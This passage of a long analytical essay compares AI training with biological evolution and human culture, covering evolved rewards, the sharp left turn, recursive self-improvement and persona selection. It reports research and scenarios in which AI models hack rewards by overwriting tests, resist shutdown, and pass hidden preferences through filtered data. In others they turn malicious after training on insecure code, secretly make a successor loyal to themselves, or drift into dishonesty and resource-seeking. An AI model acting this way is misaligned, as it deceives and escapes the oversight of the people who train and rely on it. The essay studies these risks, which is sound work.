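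The threshold at which happiness jumps has to move when conditions change. In a rich season when one place yields 40 on average and another 35, a forager whose threshold is still 20 would be fully happy at both, and so would have no reason to choose the better one. Rayo and Becker therefore expect happiness to adjust to what people are used to and to what others around them have. In this model, the reward that serves fitness best does not measure fitness, since a forager whose harvest doubles is soon no happier than before.

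### Simulations of evolved rewards

Selection can shape behaviour without installing any reward. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a simulated single-celled organism that moves around a dish, controlled by a program with 20 adjustable numbers. Each program has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When a program's lifetime expires, a mutated copy of a surviving program replaces it in the same body. No program receives information about its lifetime or a reward for finding food.

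In one version, the share of time spent near food rose from 3 per cent at the start to between 68 and 86 per cent. In another, Shkolnikov reversed the organism's left and right food sensors halfway through. A population that could no longer mutate steered away from food, while one that could still mutate evolved a new response. Selection alone can thus correct a behaviour, but it takes generations, whereas an animal that can learn may be able to correct its behaviour within its own lifetime.

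Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated creatures that could learn during their lifetimes. The creatures lived among edible plants, predatory carnivores, and trees where they could hide. Each inherited two small neural networks. The action network chose movements, and its weights could change with experience. The evaluation network rated the creature's current situation, and its weights stayed fixed for life. After each step, the creature compared its new rating with the previous one. Learning made the last action more likely if the rating had risen and less likely if it had fallen.

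The environment assigned no reward. If a creature's evaluation network gave nearby carnivores a high rating, the creature learned to approach them and was soon eaten. Populations with both evolution and learning were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than those with only one.

In one long-lived population, the genes for valuing plants changed little at first, because mutations in them were harmful. Later, creatures evolved to approach plants from birth. The genes for approaching plants then became stable, and the genes for valuing plants drifted. Selection can therefore stop preserving a want once the behaviour that creatures learned through it becomes innate.

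The original paper gave no statistical tests and left out many settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the experiment and ran 4,000 trials of each version, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps. They also tried replacing the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules. The table gives the average number of steps before a population died out or its trial ended.

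| What could change | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither | 905 | — |

Creatures that moved at random lasted 864 steps. The combination again did best, but learning accounted for most of the benefit, even though the learners in the second row had goals that selection had never improved. Perhaps learning helped partly by stopping creatures from repeating useless moves, such as walking into a wall. Because no trial ran beyond 2,000 steps, the results are weak evidence of how much evolved goals can contribute over longer runs.

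In these worlds, as in nature, offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned. Ackley and Littman ran another experiment in which offspring did inherit it. *Out of Control*, a book that describes their work, reports that this version found solutions almost twice as good on complicated problems. AI developers can also pass on what a model has learned, by starting a new model from the weights of an old one.

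### The reward that serves fitness best

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked directly which reward function would produce the fittest learner. They defined it as

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h(A, r, E))\big]$$

Singh and colleagues consider a learner whose environment varies at random and whose fitness depends on its life history. They define the best reward function as the one that gives the learner the highest average fitness. They tried thousands of reward functions and measured the results instead of simulating evolution.

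In their first experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The nearest corners were five moves apart, so it had at most a 59 per cent chance of reaching the food before it was thirsty again. The locations of the food and water changed from one life to the next, so each agent had to learn its own route.

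Of 3,240 reward functions, the best was the following.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This function penalises a hungry agent slightly more when it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, agents drank so much that they ate too little.

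In the second experiment, food was inside boxes that the agent had to open, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which had no benefit at the time, then began eating efficiently as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for fitness still had to learn that boxes were useful.

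Singh and colleagues call the first kind of learning local, because it fits one agent to its surroundings. They call adjusting the reward function global, because it fits the reward to many environments and to the learner's limitations. In 2010 Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued that an agent that could plan perfectly with correct knowledge would do best with fitness as its reward. A different reward helps only because real agents have limited experience and can't plan far enough ahead. The benefit of proxy rewards should therefore shrink as learners improve, but a learner that has already come to want a proxy won't necessarily drop it.

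Later researchers automated the search for rewards. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) evolved small programs as reward functions, which led to better learning than the rewards that came with the tasks. In 2020 Zeyu Zheng and colleagues used gradient descent to learn a reward function over many simulated lifetimes. The learned reward encouraged agents to explore and still worked for agents whose controls the researchers had rearranged. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had a language model write reward functions for simulated robots, and these beat rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. In all this work, somebody outside the agent still judged the rewards by a separate measure of success.

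### Whether training is more like evolution or a lifetime

Turner and Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, argue that a training run is more like a human lifetime than like evolution. Pope's main reason is that evolution searches over reward circuits and learning rules but never adjusts the connections in a living brain. Those connections change as the brain learns from whatever data it comes across. Gradient descent likewise changes the connections in a neural network directly.

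This changes the meaning of the ice cream example. In the comparison with evolution, selection trained humans for fitness but produced people who love ice cream. In Pope's comparison, people come to like ice cream because eating it gives them a reward, which is unsurprising. Modern people learned their wants in the modern world, so their behaviour is not an example of a single trained mind failing in new surroundings. Pope makes a related argument about culture and the growth of human abilities.

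Turner adds that lifetimes provide much more evidence. Evolution produced humans once, but every child is a new case of reward circuits producing values, and researchers can study how this happens. These cases show that people don't just want as much reward as possible. Most people who know that heroin would strongly activate their reward circuits avoid it for that reason. Turner attributes this to the way reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. A person who has never taken heroin has no habit of seeking it, and wants many other things that addiction would ruin. If AI training works in the same way, an agent might never try to seize control of its reward, even though doing so would earn a high reward.

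The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also prefers the lifetime comparison, but he finds it less reassuring. He imagines a designer called Ev, who wants to make humans with high inclusive fitness on the African savannah 100,000 years ago. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and carefully chooses their rewards. She makes injuries hurt, so that people avoid them, and makes sugar taste good, especially when people are hungry. She tests the design, fixes some faults, and then leaves people alone for 100,000 years.

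In this story, an intelligent designer chose every human reward on purpose, and people learned their wants within their own lives, but those wants still differed from what she had intended. Some people care deeply about the position of Jupiter or the design of a tattoo. She gave people a drive to explore their surroundings, and they use it to explore imaginary worlds in video games. Some dislike the hunger or the wandering attention she gave them and take drugs to change it. Byrnes expects the designers of advanced AI to be similarly surprised, particularly if their systems can invent technology and act for a long time without supervision.

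Ev's humans differ from her plan in two ways. They don't want exactly what brings them the most reward, and what they want is even further from what would maximise their fitness. AI training can produce both gaps, with the developers' intentions in place of fitness. Learning within a human lifetime is good evidence about the gap between goals and reward. The gap between goals and the developers' intentions depends on how well the reward expresses those intentions. Lifetime learning provides little evidence about that, because no one designs a real child's reward circuits.

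The main thing the lifetime comparison leaves out is how much more control developers have than parents. Parents can praise a child or withhold dessert, but they can't decide how rewarding sugar is or undo a dog bite that leaves a toddler afraid of dogs. Developers can restore an earlier copy of the weights and train again with different examples or rewards. Ev gave up this control when she left. Whether developers also give it up when they release an AI depends on how much they can still monitor and change.

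Developers' control over reward also has drawbacks. Evolution tested pain as a learning signal in animals over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a grader for a new coding task may be a few weeks old. People also keep learning from pain and pleasure throughout life. Most deployed language models no longer receive rewards that change their weights, so a fault in what they learned will usually remain until developers notice it and retrain them.

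A training run also starts with less structure than a lifetime does. Selection has already shaped a newborn's brain, while a network's weights are random before pretraining. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) combined simulated selection with learning but did not pass learned weights from parent to offspring. Evolved networks still learned faster, which suggests that selection had improved their starting point. An AI training run therefore has to produce some of the structure that evolution gave the newborn, as well as do the learning. It would be more accurate to compare evolution with AI research as a whole, which settles network designs, learning rules and rewards, and to compare a lifetime with one training run, while allowing for the training run's less structured start. An answer to CuriousApe11 in *natural selection vs gradient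 descent* similarly distinguishes evolution, which sets up the learner, from learning, which fits the learner to what the senses provide.

That match could change if agents do more of their learning after training. In 2016 Yan Duan and colleagues used RL to train a network with a memory on many different problems, including sets of slot machines with unknown odds. They then froze the weights and gave it new machines. The network tried several, remembered the results and settled on those that paid well. RL had acted as a slow outer process that produced a fast inner learner. Current language models also learn from what they read during a task, without changing their weights. If future agents work for months and form most of their aims in that time, then training them will have been more like the evolution of a brain than like raising a child.

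## Culture and the sudden growth of human abilities

Culture here means everything that people or animals learn from each other instead of inheriting through their genes. It lets children learn what earlier generations worked out, such as farming and long division, and it can change much faster than genes do. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet people went from the first farms to the Moon in about 12,000. Some AI safety researchers expect AI abilities to grow suddenly in a similar way.

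### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), called this prediction the sharp left turn. He expects that some AI will eventually master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them, much as humans built rockets although evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. He also expects that the training that had kept the AI's goals acceptable will fail at the same time.

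He treats abilities and goals differently because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and make plans that work. These lessons are useful whatever an agent wants, so learning them doesn't correct its goals, and can even undo earlier training. In his example, a fictional company trains AIs to let operators remove them from video games, and concludes that alignment is easy. One of these AIs then becomes far more capable, works out that it can't achieve much once it is switched off, and starts to resist.

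Other researchers think that goals will carry over better than abilities. Their argument, as Byrnes summarises it in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, is that people usually know what they want before they know how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to create a plague can still oppose creating one, and an AI could learn that preference from people long before it had the ability. This works if the AI has really acquired the preference, but Soares worries that it will have acquired only a habit that looked the same during training.

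### Pope's calculation

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the sudden growth of human abilities had a cause that is missing from AI training. In most species, he writes, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes reach the next generation. Human culture removed this bottleneck by passing on some of what each generation had learned.

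He estimates the effect by supposing that a brain makes two learning updates per second, that a generation lasts 20 years, and that one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the common stock of knowledge:

$$\frac{2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20}{10{,}000} \approx 126{,}000$$

The top line is about 1.26 billion updates per person per generation. Pope rounds the result and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

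The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on counting a whole generation of natural selection as one update, worth no more than half a second of learning. MacKay estimates that a population whose members recombine their genes could gain up to 10,000 bits per generation. The table shows what happens if selection gains 10,000 bits per generation and a brain update is worth 1 bit, and if people hand down less than Pope assumes.

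| Share of learning handed down | Selection gains 1 bit per generation | Selection gains 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 times faster | 13 times faster |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,260 times faster | 8 times slower |

Nobody has measured the share handed down or the value of an average brain update. The calculation also counts only one brain, although millions of people can each discover something different. Culture has outpaced genes in recent millennia, so the last cell of the table can't describe modern humans. But the size of Pope's ratio comes from his assumptions, so it isn't independent evidence for his explanation.

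Pope's more important claim is that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their effort into training one large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and making one small change to the design. He grants that each new model usually starts from scratch, but it also uses much more computing power than the last one. If each model used four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier training runs together would use only a third as much as the newest one, so reusing everything learned in them would not help very much.

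Researchers have tried training methods in which an outer process shapes an inner one, much as evolution produced brains that learn. Pope mentions one that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner process than in its outer one, far less than a billion times more. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner process.

Deployed models lose much of what they learn. An agent may spend hours working out how a company's software fits together, and unless somebody saves its notes or trains a model on its work, the next copy has to start again. Kulveit makes a similar point in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, using the example of explaining something to GPT-4 and then opening a new chat window. Pope's comparison of training runs doesn't measure this loss, so developers could still make large gains by preserving what deployed agents learn.

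### Culture before the jump

Pope's account also requires other animals to have passed on almost nothing apart from their genes. If human ancestors already passed on one part in a million, then by his own figures their culture moved 1,260 times faster than genes, long before the sudden growth of human abilities. Kulveit argues that animals have always had ways around the genetic bottleneck. Parents teach their young or let them copy, mothers pass on useful microbes, and beavers leave dams for their descendants. Because such inheritance is so useful, he doubts that evolution left huge gains from it unused until humans appeared.

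Field studies support his view that culture is old and widespread. In 1999 Andrew Whiten and colleagues listed 39 chimpanzee behaviours, including ways of using tools and grooming, that were common in some communities and absent in others for no obvious ecological reason. In 2007 Julio Mercader and colleagues described stones from Ivory Coast that chimpanzees had used to crack nuts about 4,300 years ago.

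Animals can also pass on skills that they rarely or never invent for themselves. In a study published in 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees a box that released peanuts if an animal pulled out a drawer, put a ball in it and pushed it shut. None solved it in three months. After the researchers trained two chimpanzees to do it, 14 others learned the skill. In a 2017 experiment with homing pigeons, Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird of a pair with a newcomer. Over five such generations the routes became more direct, so the birds were improving on what they had learned from earlier birds.

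These improvements remain small next to what people do. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the final stage in 30 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The successful children had more help from others, who showed them what to do, talked them through it and shared their rewards. Pope could fairly reply that people still transmit far more than other animals do, and that his argument depends on this difference.

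The archaeological record suggests that human culture built up slowly at first. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make tools from 57 sites and found that, for more than two million years, the number stayed roughly within what one person or ape could work out without much cultural help. Toolmaking became clearly more complex about 600,000 years ago, well before *Homo sapiens*. Stone survives better than rope or stories, so the count may miss earlier skills. Even so, a change that took hundreds of thousands of years is hard to call sudden. Population growth, language and farming may each have contributed to the much faster change that followed.

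Kulveit thinks quite different explanations could also fit this history. He imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string casts a spell that raises an ancestor's fitness by 50 per cent. Such ancestors might have had ample capacity to teach their young but not yet have found the string, and their abilities would jump once somebody did. He suggests that symbolic language could have been such a discovery. He also thinks culture began a second evolutionary search, in which ideas compete to be copied, and that this search found fire and trade much faster than genetic evolution could have.

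Byrnes thinks Pope leaves out part of what makes culture powerful. Besides passing ideas on, people have to pick out the good ones and build on them, since a society that only transmitted ideas faster could fill up with nonsense. His example is mathematicians who lock themselves in a building for a month with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data.

### Whether a known cause settles the matter

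Pope concludes that, if he is right about the cause, the human case has no bearing on how fast AI will develop. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers have nothing to learn from that company, since they would never do the same.

One critic answers that if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years, and people had deliberately pursued genetic fitness once they understood it, everybody would have found this reassuring about AI. The critic concludes that the opposite history must be at least a little worrying, and adds that if the company with the landmines had come to dominate the car market, this would be evidence about how far to trust car makers.

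The thought experiment shows that the human case is evidence for anyone still unsure how abilities grow, but not that the evidence is strong. Someone could consistently ignore the human case if they were certain of Pope's explanation and certain that nothing like it applied to AI, but people know too little about early culture to justify that much certainty. It is reasonable to conclude that human history makes a jump in AI abilities somewhat more plausible, and that evidence from AI development itself should count for much more.

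### Models that learn from other models

Developers already pass learning from one AI model to another. The simplest method is distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. One student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model directly with RL, it solved only 47 per cent. The student had gained abilities that a larger model developed through RL, much as people learn from other people's discoveries.

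Teachers can pass on preferences as well as skills. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers from the lists and trained a copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. The transfer largely failed when teacher and student came from different base models, so it seems to depend on similar weights and not on any message in the numbers. A developer who removes every visible trace of a bad motive from a teacher's output may therefore still pass the motive on to the student.

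Errors can also build up over generations. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. Rare kinds of content disappeared first, and the text eventually became gibberish. Other researchers avoided this collapse by keeping the original human data and adding the new text to it. DeepSeek kept only answers that passed its checks. This fits Byrnes's point that transmission leads to lasting progress only when combined with selection.

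Pope thinks AIs that refine their own training data could lead to very fast progress. He considers them riskier than AIs that improve network design, because a model gets its values mostly from data. He expects the direct effects of training on such data to be manageable, but the effects of repeating the process over many generations of models are harder to predict.

### AI research by AI

Pope also allows for the other route to fast progress, in which AI systems do AI research and better systems speed up the creation of still better ones. Soares did not have this in mind, since humans outstripped other animals without redesigning their brains. But it could produce the jump he fears, and the use of AI systems to do AI research has advanced a great deal since 2023.

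In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that this means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In over 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least does large parts of the task under close direction. Claude does none of the work without people. The company produced these figures itself from internal records such as messages between staff, and they do not measure how much faster the work goes.

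Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more people or computers. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They also track algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers can reach the same ability with half the computing. Progress accelerates by itself if

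$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{x}_{\text{research gain per point}} \times \underbrace{6.5}_{\text{points per unit of log efficiency}} > 1$$

The 1 reflects their rough estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. Research effort would therefore have to triple every time efficiency does to keep up the pace. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index, so AI can supply the extra effort by itself only if each point makes research about 15 per cent more productive. Seven such gains compound to nearly a tripling.

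The actual gain per point seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear. This works out at 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

Their conclusion that progress is not yet accelerating by itself is sensitive to the inputs. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. They also list a recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and even the average gain would exceed it. The calculation helps show what to measure, but it can't rule out that progress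 is close to the threshold or has already passed it.

Bottlenecks could still stop an acceleration soon after it begins. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls only to 55 per cent of its original level, and it cannot fall below half unless the other process also becomes cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports such a limit at Anthropic, where people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Systems might also become much better at AI research, where tests can check many of the results, without improving as fast at work that is harder to check.

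For the sharp left turn, the speed at which abilities rise matters mainly because it affects what developers can do in the meantime. Pope expects a more gradual rise than the human one, with time to run experiments on each new generation of models. He listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent technical advances, and expected none of the advances to break any of the methods. People made those advances, however, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that a sudden acceleration would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Human review is a check that evolution lacked, but it is also one of the bottlenecks on progress, so a company in a hurry has a reason to remove it.

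## Learning from human text before any reward

Pretraining teaches a neural network a large part of written human culture before it receives any reward. Evolution had no such step. Selection could make people want sweet food or the safety of their children, but it couldn't make them want genetic fitness, because our distant ancestors had no concept of fitness.

A pretrained language model already has most of the concepts that its developers use to state their aims. It can explain honesty and tell a misleading answer from a frank one. RL could therefore, in principle, make honesty itself one of the model's goals. This undercuts Yudkowsky and Soares's first reason for expecting proxy goals, that the learner is too simple to understand what would serve it.

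But a network can understand a concept without being motivated by it, just as a con artist can understand trust very well without being trustworthy. Pretraining scores a network only on how well it predicts text. Because people write about both cruelty and kindness, the network has to learn about both, and its score doesn't depend on which it prefers. It also learns what examiners and bosses like to hear, so RL could strengthen a goal of pleasing the grader instead of honesty. Training therefore still can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour, which was the second reason for expecting proxy goals.

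### Imitation and commerce instead of survival

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds* (2025), compares the pressures that shape animals and language models. He traces animals' drives for self-preservation, status and reproduction to natural selection in a dangerous world full of rivals. A language model gets most of its training signal from imitating human text. He thinks RL then gives it an urge to guess what the task is and collect the reward. Companies also compare versions of a model by how many people use them each day, which in his view makes models crave approval. He calls the whole process commercial evolution.

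Karpathy infers these drives from the pressures and doesn't test for them. A model that never had to survive could still wish to, because human writing is full of people who fear death, and the model could pick up that fear from text even if no grader rewarded it. Karpathy allows for this when he says that language models are rooted in animal intelligence through the human writing they absorb.

### Selecting a character

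In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a more detailed account of what a model learns from text. They work at Anthropic and say the idea is not original to them. To continue a story about a woman who asks a jealous colleague for a reference, a network has to model what each of them knows and wants. Pretraining therefore teaches it to portray a huge range of characters, or personas, including fictional robots. Later training selects and adjusts one of these, the helpful Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves.

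On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure computer code also began expressing a desire to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, even though the code itself has little to do with such a desire. When the researchers changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code, the model did not show this wider malice. In a related experiment, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also claimed that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

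A team at OpenAI found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger when training on bad answers made the model malicious. Strengthening the pattern made the model's behaviour worse, and suppressing it made the behaviour better. The pattern is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training on bad answers drew on a character the model had already learned.

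In the online discussion of *The persona selection model*, a critic objects that its defenders could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the account would also have seemed to fit if training on such code had not produced malice. A co-author replies that what matters is the change from the original model, and that the training examples looked worse than carelessness. In about a sixth of them, the model gave every user full access to a file without being asked. The critic admits that the bird names are harder to explain away, but would still prefer surprising predictions made in advance. That seems right to me, since people proposed much of this account after seeing the results.

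It is also unclear whether the Assistant is the only thing in the network with goals. At one extreme, the network could have no goals of its own and run the character as an operating system runs a program. At the other, it could have alien goals and only be playing the part. Marks and colleagues describe a possibility in between. Suppose a network can portray one character whose knowledge runs to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020, and that developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to switch to the second character whenever the subject comes up. Neither character would be lying, but the system would still be hiding what it knows.

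One of their experiments found preferences like the Assistant's in text outside its own lines. They wrote a message in which a user would ask an easy probability question if a coin landed heads, or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. They stopped just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many such messages, the same model before post-training typically gave each result a probability of about half. The experiment doesn't establish whether the Assistant's traits had spread to everything the network wrote or the network had acquired preferences of its own.

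### Changing the text

If models take their characters from text, changing the text should change their behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, which differed only in what they learned about AI. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers discarded about 9 per cent of the documents to remove most text about AI. The other two learned from ordinary text with about 1 per cent invented documents added, such as news stories and film plots. AIs in these documents behaved badly in one set and well in the other when the stakes were high.

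The researchers then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action. In one situation, the model could secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first column of results but not those in the second.

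| Text about AI | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the first and third versions may have had no strong preference either way. The clearest result is that adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones, and that this effect carried over to situations the examples had not covered. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of this training achieved most of the benefit.

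All four versions were then trained further in the same way, on conversations and on people's or models' preferences between answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version with ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the version with good examples. The version with bad examples also did better than the version with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned early to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to correct later, though they also found that some ways of adding bad examples did lasting harm.

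In January 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic reported a less durable effect. They trained models on invented documents that described Claude as either prone or averse to reward hacking. The models' behaviour shifted in the direction described, but ordinary post-training removed the most severe behaviour, such as overwriting a program's tests.

These experiments are good evidence that text can influence a model's values without any reward, but weaker evidence about what a capable agent will do after a great deal of RL. Tice and colleagues used a small model that picked between two written options, and their further training did not include RL on long tasks. Choosing the right answer about a successor is also much easier than building one honestly when nobody can check the work.

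### Human preferences and the case for doom

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, cite the human character of current models as evidence against the argument from evolution. They founded Mechanize, which sells RL environments to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in continued AI training. Yudkowsky and Soares treat misconduct such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery and a chatbot's praise of Hitler as a sign of alien drives. Barnett and his coauthors point out that all of it is recognisably human and most of it is rare. They argue that if models had alien motives, the huge number of conversations in unfamiliar situations should have revealed them.

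Yudkowsky and Soares reply in advance that a model's friendly words prove little, because developers trained it until it produced them. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. Any behaviour is compatible with a hidden motive, so the suspicion isn't worth much without specific evidence. The comparison is of limited help, because people have long experience of how colleagues who bring cookies behave, but nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could get away with seizing power. Still, people who treat bad behaviour as confirming their theory and good behaviour as uninformative need to say what would count against it.

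Some commenters on the essay reply that certain dangers can't appear until a model is capable enough. A model that can't work out how to deceive its trainers won't do so, whatever its motives. The best reply, it seems to me, comes from another commenter, who calls the word "alien" a distraction because an ordinary person with far more power than everyone else would also be dangerous. Human text describes tyrants as well as nurses, so showing that a model's motives are human doesn't show that they are safe. But human motives are easier to anticipate and test for, which counts against the claim that an AI's wants are practically impossible to predict.

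The essay also repeats the argument that gradient descent controls behaviour far more closely than selection on genes could. A commenter objects that having access to every weight doesn't mean developers control every weight. Developers write a fairly simple scoring rule and let a standard procedure adjust the weights, and both the rule and the procedure would fit easily into a genome. Pretraining weakens this objection, because the text provides detail that no developer could write into a scoring rule. But that detail describes how people behave, and developers want a model to copy only some of that behaviour.

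*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts persona selection for the sake of argument and still expects disaster. Text contains no real examples of a superintelligence, so RL would have to extend the Assistant into something no person has ever been. People revise their values as they learn about the world, whereas the Assistant would grow by solving programming and math problems for reward. The post argues that these processes would lead to different values, even from the same starting point.

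One commenter replies that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either. Another expects the motives that developers have already strengthened to persist as the model improves. On that view, the worry is a character that always resented its work and hid its resentment until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. The texts do contain many examples of trustworthy researchers of human ability, and a third commenter suggests aiming first for AI researchers roughly like them, who could then help with their more capable successors.

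### When reinforcement learning takes a larger share

All of this depends on how much of a model's character remains after RL, and RL has grown quickly. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and developers then turned to RL. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that later training produced 18 months of improvements.

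The few published figures vary widely. DeepSeek said in December 2025 that post-training its V3.2 model had taken more than 10 per cent as much computing as pretraining. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the programming-tool company Cursor, reports that post-training took more computing than pretraining the base model had, with 20 times as much RL as for the previous version. For Composer 2.5, Cursor gives a figure of 85 per cent for "additional training and RL", but doesn't separate RL from further learning by prediction. These are companies' own figures, and specialised coding models may not be typical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that data on the scaling of RL are thin.

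RL's share of training compute need not keep rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to find how to divide a fixed computing budget among training stages for the best performance. In this model, pretraining gets the largest share, and the best share for RL first rises and then falls as the budget grows. A developer could still give RL more than the best share.

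The amount of compute used in a training stage is a poor measure of its influence on a model's values. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit per episode, far less than pretraining on the same amount of text, but choosing among characters a model can already portray takes little information. Picking one out of 1,000 equally likely characters takes about 10 bits. RL could therefore add little to what a model knows and still determine which character it becomes.

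*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how heavier RL might also change the character itself. A commenter on *The persona selection model* quotes the passage. In the scenario, pretraining gives a model roughly human concepts, and the next stage makes it a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Long training on difficult tasks then distorts this identity. The model's idea of honesty loosens until it no longer counts convenient falsehoods as lies. It begins to gather resources to help its users, and after enough reward it gathers them for their own sake.

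Marks and colleagues accept that much more RL could produce goals that don't come from any character in the text. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require them. They still expect training to reuse characters where possible, much as evolution turned the same forelimb into a bat's wing and a whale's flipper. They have the impression that the Assistant's character predicted behaviour as well at the end of 2025 as before, even though the use of RL grew that year. They think this could change if developers train models for work that no human-like character would do, such as running hundreds of factories directly. Text about earlier AI systems might help to preserve the Assistant, because each new model learns from it what an AI assistant is like. But even an Assistant that began as a human-like character might be as hard to predict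 from human behaviour as flight is from walking, if RL changed it as much as evolution changed the bat's forelimb.

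## What evolution left humans wanting

AI models are only a few years old, so there is little evidence of how their goals hold up when their surroundings change. Humans provide a longer record. Their basic drives evolved among small groups of foragers, and most people now live among supermarkets, schools and pharmacies. Biologists use the term "evolutionary mismatch" for a trait that helped an organism's ancestors but no longer helps, or even does harm, in new surroundings.

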